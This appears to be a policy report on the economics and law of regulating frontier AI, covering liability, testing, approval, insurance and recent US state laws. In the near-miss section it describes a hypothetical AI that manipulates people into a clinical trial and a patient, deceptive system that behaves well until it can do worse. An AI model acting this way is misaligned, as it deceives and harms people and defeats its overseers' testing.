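Suppose there are 99 households and the AI would earn $1,000. The developer will release it as long as its own harm is no more than $1,000. But the households are harmed too, which makes 100 parties including the developer, so the release does more harm than good once each of them suffers more than $10.

A mandatory test does not solve this problem by itself. If the test shows that each person would suffer $50 of harm, the total harm is $5,000 and society would be better off without the AI. The developer still releases the AI, because the developer would earn $1,000 and suffer only $50 of the harm.

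A regulator with a veto would stop that release, but by then the developer has already decided how novel to make its AI. For example, suppose it can choose between two designs. The cautious one would earn $1,000 and harm nobody. The ambitious one has a 90% chance of earning $1,200 while doing $8 of harm to each person, and a 10% chance of being so harmful that the regulator refuses it. If the harm is $8 each, the regulator approves the ambitious design, because the $1,200 it earns is more than the $800 of total harm.

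| | Developer's expected gain | Society's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious design | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Ambitious design | $1,073 | $360 |

The developer picks the ambitious design, although society would be much better off with the cautious one. The regulator can only judge whether the finished AI is better than nothing, because the developer never built the cautious design.

Liability corrects that choice. If the developer has to compensate the 99 households, it pays them $792 when the ambitious design is approved and keeps $400 after its own harm. With the 10% chance of refusal, it expects $360 from that design, so it builds the cautious one instead. Guerreiro and colleagues found that unlimited liability leads the developer to choose the best design and make the right decisions about testing and release.

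Real companies have limited liability, which the economists represent by capping damages at the revenue earned in each period. Suppose an untested AI would earn $1,000 but has a 10% chance of costing each person $500. The total expected harm is $5,000, but the developer expects to pay only $100 in damages and to suffer $50 of that harm itself, so it still gains $850 on average by releasing the AI at once.

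A mandatory test removes that gamble. If the test reveals the harm, the developer knows that damages would take all its revenue and it would suffer $500 as well, so it withdraws the AI without an order from the regulator. If the test finds no harm, the developer can sell with confidence. Testing and limited liability together therefore come close to the best outcome when testing costs little.

In the model, the main drawback of testing is that the developer has to wait before selling to everyone. If customers will use an AI for five years, a three-month test takes up only 5% of that time. Even this delay may be unnecessary for a system similar to one already in use, because the risk is low enough to justify immediate release.

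The result depends on a test that reveals the harm perfectly after a tiny number of people have used the AI. Such a test might be realistic for a product whose harm grows steadily with the number of users, such as one that spreads false information. It is much less realistic for a rare catastrophe, because a small group of ordinary users may not include the criminal who would use a model to attack a hospital.

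### When developers and regulators disagree about the risk

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) favour approval in a later paper, also titled *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Here they take the AI as given, so the developer no longer chooses how novel to make it. They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society and that the regulator cannot observe a developer's true beliefs.

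Liability works badly when a developer thinks harm is less likely than society does, even if the developer could pay any amount. Suppose society puts the chance of $50 billion in damage at 10%, while the developer puts it at 1%. The expected damage is $5 billion by society's estimate and $500 million by the developer's. A developer that expects to earn $2 billion will go ahead, even if it is certain it would have to pay for all the damage.

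A tax collected before release could use the regulator's estimate instead. But the right tax also has to correct for the developer's optimism about what testing will show, so a developer could pay less by pretending to be pessimistic. Guerreiro and colleagues found that an approval rule avoids this problem because the regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Under this rule, the regulator decides how many people may use the AI in a trial, then allows or forbids a full release after seeing the results.

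The size of the trial involves a trade-off, because more users make a useful result more likely but expose more people to harm. Imagine an AI that 100 million people might eventually use, with a trial that is certain to be informative if it includes 1 million of them. In the model, the chance of learning something rises quickly at first and then more slowly. One version of the formula is

chance of learning = √(people in the trial / 1 million)

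Suppose that learning about the risk is worth $1 for each eventual user, or $100 million in total, and that each person in the trial adds $100 of expected harm to society, net of benefits. The best trial then has 250,000 people. Its 50% chance of being informative is worth $50 million, and its expected net harm is $25 million. A developer that expected only half as much harm would choose a trial of 1 million people. Mandatory testing therefore sometimes means limiting a developer to a smaller trial than it wants.

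Some developers already limit releases without being ordered to. Guerreiro and colleagues point to Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic gave restricted access to its Claude Mythos model in April 2026. In their model, a developer tests voluntarily if it would suffer enough from the harm. But it releases the AI to everyone in some cases where waiting would be better for society.

Approval does well here partly because the economists judge every outcome by society's estimate of the risk and assume that the regulator shares it. If the developers' estimate turns out to be right, the regulator will hold back useful models. Guerreiro and colleagues also warn that large companies might sway the regulator, a possibility the calculations leave out.

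The two papers address different mistakes. Liability discourages a developer from designing something too risky, and a veto stops a developer that sincerely underestimates the danger. A government worried about both mistakes has a reason to use both policies, but neither paper shows that combining them would be best.

### Releasing AI gradually

Regulators can approve a technology for some users without approving it for everyone. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) studied how quickly different parts of the economy should adopt a technology while people are still learning about its dangers. They found that adoption should be gradual and should usually speed up over time.

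Suppose using a new AI system this year would bring $10 billion in benefits but also have a 10% chance of causing $150 billion in irreversible damage. Researchers will know by next year whether the danger is real. Waiting costs $10 billion and avoids an expected loss of $15 billion, so society's expected gain from waiting is $5 billion. Low-risk uses could start at once if they could not cause the damage.

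Faster progress in a technology can strengthen the case for delaying its release. If the system became twice as productive and the possible damage also doubled, society's gain from waiting would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. Acemoglu and Lensman found the same effect in their model when damages are large and rise in proportion to productivity.

Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* describes their remedy as a tax on machine learning combined with limits on its use in particular sectors, rather than approval of individual models. A government could combine such limits with approval by permitting a model for some uses before others. It might approve a model for drafting letters long before approving it for running a power grid. Limits on use do less to stop criminals, who would ignore them.

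Whether to delay release depends largely on how people learn about the danger. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, they learn more as time passes, so waiting is informative. Gans (2024) instead assumes that people learn by using the technology, and shows that this can justify faster adoption if they can later withdraw it. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers but cannot recall one that thousands of people have downloaded, so the case for releasing early to learn is much weaker for downloadable models.

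### What approval costs investors

Like other safety rules, approval raises the multiple that a success has to pay. For the seven-year project with a one in ten chance of success, that multiple was 22 at a cost of capital of 12%. If a regulator approves 80% of finished models and takes six months to decide, it becomes

M = 1.12^7.5 / (0.1 × 0.8) = 29

| Rule | Multiple needed on success |
|---|---|
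| No approval needed | 22 |
| Every model passes after six months | 23 |
| 80% pass at once | 28 |
| 80% pass after six months | 29 |
| 80% pass after six months, and half of the others pass a year later | 26 |

The refusals raise the multiple more than the delay does. Letting developers resubmit a refused model lowers the multiple again, because a developer that can repair its model loses much less than one that has to abandon it.

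If a success still pays only 22 times the investment, the expected return falls from 12% to about 8% a year, and investors who can earn 12% elsewhere will leave. If a success pays 60 times the investment, the expected return falls from 29% to 23%, and investors would still fund the project, with a smaller surplus. The rule could therefore stop marginal projects but not the most profitable ones.

Who should bear the difference depends on why the regulator refused the models. Suppose that 15 of every 100 finished models would do more harm than good, and that the regulator refuses those 15 and another five by mistake. A regulator that refused only the 15 harmful models, and did so without delay, would raise the multiple from 22 to 26. Investors should bear that part of the difference, because the refused models could have earned money only by harming other people.

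Mistakes and waiting account for the rise from 26 to 29, and they benefit nobody. The government could reduce them by hiring more examiners, setting deadlines or looking at early results before the developer pays for a full training run. Developers might gladly pay a fee for this, since removing the six-month wait on a $100 million project would reduce the payout needed from a success by about $160 million.

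Customers can also pay part of the cost through higher prices. They do so in medicine, where the law gives an approved drug a period of exclusivity during which competitors may not sell the same product. An AI developer can't raise prices as much if its customers can switch to a foreign model that needed no approval. Requiring approval for every model sold in the country, wherever the company is based, would remove the foreign developer's advantage.

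### Whether approval protects established developers

The cost of applying for approval is hardest on small companies. A $30 million application would be about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026, but 30% of the money available to a startup that had raised $100 million. The startup would also have to keep paying its staff while it waited for a decision. If it gave up, Anthropic would have one fewer competitor and might be able to charge more.

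An approval system may even work better with few companies. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that regulators can watch a handful of firms more easily, though they say nobody has proved this. A government that wants both close oversight and strong competition may have to pay for more examiners or subsidise testing by small developers.

Uncertainty can also discourage newcomers. Gans cites research by Galasso and Luo, who found that patenting of medical implants fell by 35% after it became possible that product liability would be extended. The example concerns liability rather than approval, but vague approval standards could have a similar effect, because a startup could not tell investors how likely it was to win approval.

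Established developers sometimes support regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois law on frontier AI, according to the Daily Herald. Their support is only weak evidence that they wanted protection from competitors, because the law's heaviest duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They may have wanted similar rules in every state, or thought the law was good.

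Exempting small companies limits the damage to competition, but it only makes sense if small companies build less dangerous models. A company with little revenue could train or modify a model that helps people attack computer networks. An approval rule based on what a model can do would cover that case, but the regulator would first need a way to identify which models to review.

### What the law requires now

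Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the strictest testing requirements of the three American state laws on frontier AI. Before or when it releases a new frontier model, a large developer must publish a report summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in specified ways, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

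From 2028, large developers must also publish a framework describing how they manage these risks, and hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the law. The auditor must not have a financial interest in the developer, and the developer must not make the auditor's pay depend on the findings. The developer must publish the audit report within 30 days but can black out trade secrets and security information.

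A bad test result does not stop sales under these provisions. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee, but the filing requirement does not depend on how safe the model is. The audit checks whether the developer followed the rules, so a company could pass the audit with a dangerous model if it had accurately reported the danger.

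The Illinois law puts some pressure on developers to respect their own limits. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* lists failure to follow one's own framework among the violations that can lead to a fine. If a developer has promised not to release a model above a certain level of risk, releasing it anyway breaks the law. But developers write these promises themselves, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the maximum fine at $1 million for a first violation, an amount Anthropic takes in about every 12 minutes, and $3 million for later ones.

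New York's RAISE Act sets the same maximum fines and follows a similar template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, but does not require annual audits. Neither does California's frontier AI law. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, only the attorney general can enforce the law in New York and Illinois, and people cannot sue under it. These laws make test results more visible but do not let a regulator refuse a model because of them.

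Other proposals would change who does the checking. DLA Piper (2026) describes a plan for the federal government to license independent verification organisations, which large developers would hire as auditors. Virginia has told its officials to study whether such a system could work. Licensing might make auditors more competent and less dependent on their clients, but the government would still have to decide what happens when a model fails.

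The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them and reduce serious risks, and it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, 3% would be about $1 billion. Developers do not need approval before they release a general-purpose model, but the European Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one, and can fine a developer that refuses. A bad test result can therefore stop sales in Europe, but only if the Commission acts on it.

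The US government has blocked access to AI models without a law requiring approval. A White House executive order set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models and stated that they should not be interpreted as a licensing system. According to the libertarian Cato Institute, when Anthropic decided to widen access to its Fable and Mythos models, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic said this was so hard to enforce that it had to shut the models down. Fable returned weeks later with new safeguards, and OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 after a reported request from the White House.

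Cato calls this "a licensing system in disguise" and argues that it was worse than a formal one. The government published no standard or expert report and offered no formal way to appeal. Cato also opposes FDA-style approval, so it objects to more than the procedure. But the episode is also a problem for people who support approval as an incentive, because Anthropic could hardly have spent money in advance to meet a standard that nobody had published.

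## The view that developers should pay for the danger, with relief for those who test

A developer that is liable for harm pays for whatever damage its models do, so it knows what to aim for without a published standard. If it removes a danger, it keeps the money it would otherwise have paid to victims. Supporters of liability think this also shows which profits are worth having. A developer that had to cover the expected harm from the coding project described at the start of the report would drop the project unless it could make the agent safe for less than the $10 million the project earns. On this view, high returns need no defence or cap if they remain after the company has paid for the harm.

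In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil responds to the worry that liability would hold back innovation. He argues that if the benefits of faster development outweigh the risks, developers and their customers will pay for the damage and continue at roughly the same pace. Liability slows them down only when the expected damage approaches the benefits, and society should want them to be careful in that case.

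The argument is weaker if much of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer. Suppose a model would earn its developer $1 billion, bring outsiders $3 billion in benefits and cause them $2 billion in expected harm. Society would gain $2 billion, but a fully liable developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Governments could correct this by paying for some research directly. Weil accepts that liability leaves safety research underfunded and suggests prizes and subsidies for it.

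### Negligence and strict liability

Under negligence law, victims have to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that proper care would have prevented their injury. Courts interpret reasonable care narrowly. After a road accident, they ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to others. Weil thinks a developer that had done the usual safety training and testing would probably escape liability if a criminal got around its safeguards and ran a huge scam, even if its engineers had known the safeguards were weak.

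He wants courts to apply strict liability, under which the developer pays for harm even if it was careful. American law already does this for abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Suppose a model still has $80 million of expected harm after the usual tests, and safety work beyond the usual standard would halve that at a cost of $30 million. Under negligence law, a developer that has met the usual standard has no financial reason to do the extra work. Under strict liability, the work would reduce the damages it expects to pay by $40 million, which is more than the work costs.

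Negligence law may be more demanding than Weil suggests. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out in *Catastrophic Liability* that American courts can find an entire industry's common practice unreasonable. Although tugboats commonly lacked working radio receivers, a court held in 1932 that a tug without one breached the duty of care, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo lost. Kierans and colleagues conclude that voluntary AI safety standards already carry some legal weight. But nobody has a precaution as cheap and well understood as a radio for a model that deceives its testers, so a court would find it hard to say what the developer should have done.

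### When the damage exceeds what the company owns

A penalty cannot take more than a company owns. A developer with $100 billion in assets and a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage therefore expects to pay only $100 million, although the expected harm is $1 billion. If $250 million of safety work would remove the danger, doing it would leave society $750 million better off but the developer $150 million worse off. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem, from the work of Steven Shavell. Strict liability does not solve it, because the developer still cannot pay more than it owns.

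The problem affects some safety measures more than others. Halving the chance of the disaster would save the public $500 million in expected harm and the company $50 million. Reducing the damage from $1 trillion to $200 billion would save the public $800 million and the company nothing, because either amount would bankrupt it. A developer in this position has little financial reason to invest in containing a disaster, for example by making a model easier to shut down once it has spread through other people's networks.

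A company can also reduce the amount it has at stake. If it moved the project into a subsidiary with $1 billion in assets, its expected payment would fall to $1 million, unless a court made the parent company pay as well.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil proposes charging developers before a catastrophe happens. Courts would look for near misses, in which an AI system did limited harm but could easily have done far more. In these cases, the developer would pay punitive damages for the uninsurable risk it had created, on top of ordinary compensation.

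He imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a drug with dangerous side effects. It cannot find enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into taking part, and some of them become seriously ill and sue. Ordinary damages would cover their injuries. But the case also shows that the system deceives people when neither its developer nor the drug company wants it to. A system that understood its situation better might have behaved well until it had a chance to do something much worse.

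The size of the punitive damages depends on how many near misses occur for each catastrophe. In the trillion-dollar example, a catastrophe would leave $900 billion unpaid, and courts would have to spread that sum over the near misses.

| Near misses for each catastrophe | Punitive damages for each near miss |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | $900 million |
| 100 | $9 billion |
| 10 | $90 billion |
| 1 | $900 billion |

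With ten near misses for each catastrophe, the developer has about a 1% chance of having to pay $90 billion. That adds $900 million to its expected costs, raising them to the full $1 billion. With only one near miss for each catastrophe, the damages would be nine times what the company owns, so the remedy would fail.

Courts need more near misses to deal with larger catastrophes. Weil estimates that 1,000 near misses for each catastrophe would let courts deal with harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, while ten would probably be too few for the most extreme risks. If courts valued each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, human extinction would cost $80,000 trillion. A developer with $100 billion would face the full expected cost only if there were about 800,000 near misses for each extinction.

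The remedy is therefore weakest against the patient, deceptive system that Weil describes, because such a system would give few warnings. If near misses turn out to be rare, he thinks governments may need an approval rule as a backstop. Courts would also have to estimate the size of a disaster that never happened, and the two sides' experts could easily differ by a factor of a hundred. Developers facing a possible bill of $90 billion would have a strong reason to settle quickly and quietly. Worse, they might train a model to avoid the small failures that lead to lawsuits without fixing the cause.

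Some harms would never lead to a successful lawsuit. Weil's examples include election interference, where no individual victim could sue. A developer might also publish a model that helps competitors catch up, which could push other companies to release their own models carelessly. Victims of those models could not sue the first developer for intensifying the race. A foreign developer with no assets in the victims' country might ignore a judgment against it.

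Weil was partly responding to Anthropic, which had told California lawmakers that it preferred to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes rather than enforce rules beforehand. Anthropic would have made a developer liable only if its precautions fell short of best practice. Weil objected that best practice may not be good enough, and that nobody can sue after human extinction. Anthropic has since changed its position. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June 2026 essay in which Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing and for the government to block models that do not meet high safety standards.

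### Compulsory insurance

Governments could also make developers buy insurance for damage beyond what they could pay. Suppose the developer with $100 billion had to insure against a further $200 billion of damage. At a 0.1% chance of disaster, an insurer would have to charge at least $200 million. The developer's expected cost would rise from $100 million to $300 million, so the $250 million of safety work would be worth doing.

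With insurance, a good test result can also save a developer money long before any harm occurs. If tests convinced the insurer that the chance of disaster had fallen to 0.05%, it could cut the premium to $100 million. But if the insurer could not tell careful developers from careless ones, it would have to charge them all the same, and safety work would not lower their premiums. Weil expects insurers to rely on model evaluations when they decide which systems to cover and how much to charge. Regulators would need similar evaluations to decide how much insurance to require, and he thinks the science of testing has to improve first.

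Nuclear power offers some evidence that insurers can reward good practice. Kierans and colleagues describe research by Decker and Rauhut, who found that insurers, credit rating agencies and courts increasingly look at how nuclear operators manage risk, not just whether they meet minimum requirements. Well-documented safety practices could reduce an operator's liability and make insurance easier to get. However, insurers know far more about reactors, which have run for decades, than about frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

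Insurance may also be unable to cover the largest losses, as Anthropic conceded in its prospectus. The United States dealt with a similar shortage of nuclear insurance through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped operators' liability at the most insurance the industry could get. Kierans and colleagues suggest a similar approach for AI, in which a federal body would certify developers with good safety practices and limit their liability in return.

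Weil rejects such caps for AI. He thinks they make sense if liability exists mainly to compensate victims, but not if it is supposed to prevent catastrophes. If a certified developer's liability in the example were capped at $20 billion, its expected payment would fall from $100 million to $20 million. The public would bear the other $980 million of the $1 billion in expected harm, so certification would have to reduce the danger considerably to justify the cap.

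### Whether strict liability amounts to a ban

Jon Truby of Qatar University and his coauthors argue that strict liability would in effect ban the development of AI systems that are hard to test, according to The Regulatory Review's *Creating a Safe Testing Space for High-Risk AI*. The developer cannot rule out harm, however careful it is, and would have to pay for any harm that occurred.

Truby and his coauthors propose combining strict liability with a sandbox, in which developers would try out a system under a regulator's supervision and become liable for it only after it had passed its tests. Developers and the regulator could solve problems together, and the regulator would learn about the technology in the process. The model is a sandbox run by the UK's data protection regulator. Many of its participants were very satisfied, but their satisfaction is little evidence of whether it protected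 the public. Truby and his coauthors concede that their plan is based on examples from financial technology and may need more research before it can be applied widely to AI.

Weil sees the difficulty of testing AI as a reason to impose strict liability. Regulators don't know how to write rules that would make frontier models safe, so he would leave the decision to developers, who know the most about their models, and make them pay if they are wrong. If no available technique makes a model reasonably safe, the responsible decision may be not to release it.

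Strict liability is less like a ban than Truby and his coauthors suggest, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. For example, a developer with $100 billion in assets might expect $2 billion in profit from a model and see a 1% chance of disaster. It would still release the model, because its expected payment would be $1 billion. Compulsory insurance could be a ban, however, because the developer could not release the model if no insurer would sell the required cover.

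If the developer is not liable during a sandbox trial, people harmed by the trial may have nobody to sue, and the developer has a reason to run its riskiest experiments there. A regulator could limit the trial to informed volunteers, or the government could compensate anyone who was harmed. Neither measure would help if a model did damage outside the trial.

### Paying developers with reduced liability

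A safe harbour continues to protect a developer after release. It is worth the expected damages that the developer no longer has to pay. Lawmakers who cannot find money for a prize may like it, because victims bear the cost instead of the treasury.

That value is small for the largest dangers. The developer with $100 billion expects to pay only $100 million for the trillion-dollar disaster, so complete immunity would be worth at most $100 million to it, while the developer in the earlier prize example needed more than $167 million before it would do $50 million of safety work. A safe harbour is a stronger incentive when it covers ordinary harms. If a developer expected to pay $400 million for errors, scams and privacy breaches, immunity from those claims would be worth $400 million to it. But victims would lose that compensation, and would be better off only if the safety work prevented enough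 harm to make up for it.

Complete immunity also removes the incentive to do more than the standard requires. Suppose that after certification, $5 million of monitoring would prevent $20 million of damage. A developer liable for that damage would pay for the monitoring, but would have no financial reason to if it were immune. If the safe harbour removed only half of the liability, the developer would still pay, because the monitoring would reduce its liability by $10 million. This fits Guerreiro and colleagues' finding that testing and liability work best together.

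### How California's SB 813 lost its safe harbour

California spent a year and a half debating how much legal protection an AI developer should get in return for independent checks. In March 2025, state senator Jerry McNerney replaced the text of an unrelated bill with a plan for AI, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

| Version of SB 813 | Legal effect of certification or an audit |
|---|---|
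| March 2025 | Complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Court presumes that the developer took reasonable care, unless evidence shows otherwise |
| January 2026 | No special protection |
| July 2026 | An audit is relevant evidence but does not decide the case |
| September 2026, as signed | Same as in July |

In the March version, the attorney general would have authorised private organisations to certify AI models and applications. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of them. Academics and other experts who supported the bill argued that independent specialists could update safety standards as the technology changed. Reason Foundation's *California’s Senate Bill 813 is a novel approach to AI safety* praised the plan as a predictable way to manage risk without heavy-handed regulation, but urged lawmakers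 to be careful about who would do the certifying.

The strongest criticism came from the legislature's own staff. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious safety problems in certified self-driving software, uses it anyway and kills a pedestrian. Under the bill, the victim's family could not have sued the company or the developer. Companies that used certified AI would also have had a reason not to look for faults, because they would lose their protection only for intentional misconduct. Staff also worried that certifiers competing for customers would lower their standards.

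The Consumer Attorneys of California, a lawyers' group, added that a developer can already tell a court that it followed a good safety standard. In the group's view, immunity would change the result mainly when the standard was inadequate, which is when victims most need to be able to sue. The argument is good, but it leaves out the value of certainty. A developer cannot know in advance whether a court will accept its standard, and a lawsuit is expensive even if the developer wins.

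McNerney agreed to replace the complete defence with a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Evidence to the contrary could overcome it. This was a much smaller benefit, since victims in negligence cases already have to produce evidence that the developer was careless.

The bill stalled in May 2025. The version that returned in January 2026 would have created a state commission on AI safety standards. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists no legal protection among its provisions. TechNet, a technology trade group that had opposed the earlier version, objected that the new plan "lacks clear incentives".

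In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection added the weaker language about audits as evidence. Amendments in August removed the commission and the state's duty to write safety standards. The software trade group BSA welcomed the August changes. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), BSA still opposed the final bill because it would create separate rules for California while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026.

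### What the enacted law covers

The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria for recognising auditors as "independent verification organizations". These auditors must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Developers do not have to hire one, and the auditors may charge the companies they assess only if the payment does not depend on the result.

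The law defines a covered AI audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could confirm that a developer followed all the required procedures without finding out whether its model can help someone attack a power grid.

Only one sentence of the safe harbour remains. Under it, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" in a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. The audit does not need to have had a good result. A developer could cite an audit as evidence of care, but a victim might use the same audit to show that the developer knew about a fault and failed to fix it. It is also unclear which audits will count. The audit has to follow a standard "identified under this chapter", but after the August amendments the agency no longer has to write standards,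 only to identify and consider existing ones.

Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) also finds the sentence unclear, but suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Even a small reduction in damages could make a cheap audit worthwhile. If a developer expected to pay $400 million in damages, a $2 million audit would pay for itself if it reduced them by 0.5%. Safety work costing $50 million would have to reduce them by 12.5%, which the law does not guarantee.

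SB 813 requires little disclosure of test results. Each recognised auditor must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on its methods and on changes to its funding and governance, and may black out trade secrets and security information. The auditor does not have to identify in the report which models did badly. A companion law, AB 1405, requires audit reports to include the results, the audit's limitations and ways to fix any faults, according to Mondaq. From 2029, only registered auditors may carry out covered AI audits in California.

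On 18 September 2026 Newsom brought forward the deadline for the auditor criteria from January 2028 to May 2027. He also gave the agency until 16 November 2026 to recommend whether independent verifiers should work inside frontier developers' offices and check their risk assessments. The agency also had to advise on a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government could verify.

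## What developers' accounts show about the need for high returns

Anyone designing a prize, a veto or a liability rule has to guess how much developers can give up before investors leave. Outsiders had hardly any accounts to check their guesses against until 2026, when two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed in Hong Kong in January and Anthropic listed in New York in November. All three had to publish what they spend.

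### How much research money goes into released models

Developers use research computing for the final training run behind each released model, and also for earlier experiments, generating training data, and models they never release. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three developers' research computing went into the final runs.

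| Developer | Period | Research computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their listing documents. The researchers estimated the cost of most final runs from the number of calculations each one took:

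cost = calculations / (calculations a chip completes in an hour) × price of a chip-hour

The chips the researchers assumed can do 989 trillion calculations a second, but usually reach only 15% to 35% of that speed in training. At 25% of that speed and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^24 calculations needs 1.1 million chip-hours and costs about $2.2 million. Across the researchers' range of assumptions, the cost runs from $1.2 million to $5.6 million.

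MiniMax's share is especially uncertain because it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to about 12%, which is probably too low because the total still includes the experiments behind those models.

The OpenAI total is less reliable. Epoch AI, the research organisation that published all three estimates, took it from press reports about documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when spending for the year's last quarter was still a projection. OpenAI spread the cost of some research computing over "multiple years", and Epoch AI assumed two. If it was three, the total would be $6 billion and the share 8%. The cost of the run that produced GPT-4.5, a large model released in early 2025, is also uncertain. Epoch AI estimated that the run used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165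 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. These figures give a range of $130 million to nearly $1.2 billion, and even the highest cost is less than a quarter of the $5 billion total.

### Whether the other spending was wasted

Developers spend most of their research money on work other than training the models they sell, but that money isn't necessarily lost. The data they generate is used in the final training run, and an experiment that rules out a bad design saves them from training it at full size. Money spent on a model the developer later abandons is the closest equivalent to a drug company's spending on a drug that fails.

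Suppose a developer spends $900 million on experiments and $100 million on a final run, and is paid for the model a year later. If investors require a 12% return, the model must earn $1.12 billion after the costs of serving customers. That is about 11 times the cost of the final run, but only 1.12 times the total investment. The $900 million already includes the cost of failed experiments, even if nine out of ten failed. Investors would need a multiple like the 22 in the venture capital example only if they had a large chance of losing the whole $1 billion.

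Epoch AI's estimates cannot show how large that chance is, because they compare spending with the models released, not with what those models earned. We need a developer's revenue to estimate it.

### Anthropic's revenue now covers nearly all its costs

Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and added third-quarter results a week later. The figures below come from Hindustan Times, Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) and CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026).

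| | Revenue | Operating loss | Charge for revalued financing | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $0.04 billion | $0.6 billion | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 2024 | $0.4 billion | $3.0 billion | $5.4 billion | $8.3 billion |
| 2025 | $4.6 billion | $8.1 billion | $34.3 billion | $42.0 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | $1.3 billion | $94.3 billion | $104.0 billion |

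The operating loss is the best guide to what research costs investors, because it is the part of the company's total costs, including those of failed experiments, that revenue doesn't cover. In 2025, Anthropic spent $2.76 for every dollar of revenue. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent $1.04, although its computing costs rose to $18.8 billion, from Mint's figure of $7.3 billion for all of 2025. The 2026 costs include $2.1 billion for a donation programme, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $800 million.

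Anthropic's customers already pay for nearly all of its failed experiments. Tom's Hardware estimates that in the first half of 2026 the company kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after the cost of running its models for customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing as well. Most of that 66 cents goes to research.

That research doesn't earn revenue for long. OnlyCFO (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, quotes Anthropic's disclosure that models released in the previous six months earned over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. An ordinary software company can sell a product for years after writing it, but Anthropic has to keep developing new models to keep its customers. OnlyCFO therefore suggests counting some of the research as a cost of current sales. Counting half of it would reduce the 85 cents to about 56, and counting all of it would leave about 26.

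A short product life is expensive, but it also lets investors find out quickly whether they will get their money back. Anthropic waits at most about 18 months between buying computing capacity and earning revenue from it. An investment that is certain to succeed and must earn 12% a year needs to return only about 1.2 times the money over 18 months, compared with 2.2 times over seven years.

### Why the reported loss was so much larger

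Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was $80.7 billion, more than a hundred times its operating loss. Most of the difference, $72.4 billion, came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments.

Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion and may swap the loan for 10 million shares. Those shares are worth $1 billion at $100 each and $3 billion if the price rises to $300. The company then has to record a loss of $2 billion, although it has paid out no money. Other shareholders bear a cost, because they give up shares worth $3 billion in return for $1 billion, but the rest of their shares have tripled in value.

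Most of Anthropic's $80.7 billion loss thus corresponds to high returns that the investors who hold these instruments have already made on paper, so the loss does not prove that investors need high returns.

### Money raised and money promised

By 30 June 2026, Anthropic had raised a total of $141.1 billion. At the end of September, it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. Since its founding, it had spent about $9 billion more than it took in from customers and other sources. The commentator Zvi concludes that Anthropic "has spent very little money".

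He is right about the past, but Anthropic holds the cash partly to back its future spending commitments. It has committed to purchases and leases of about $895.4 billion, almost all for computing, according to CNN Chile. It expects to pay $69.8 billion of this in the 12 months from October 2026 and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) adds that contracts without fixed amounts could cost another $150 billion to $175 billion.

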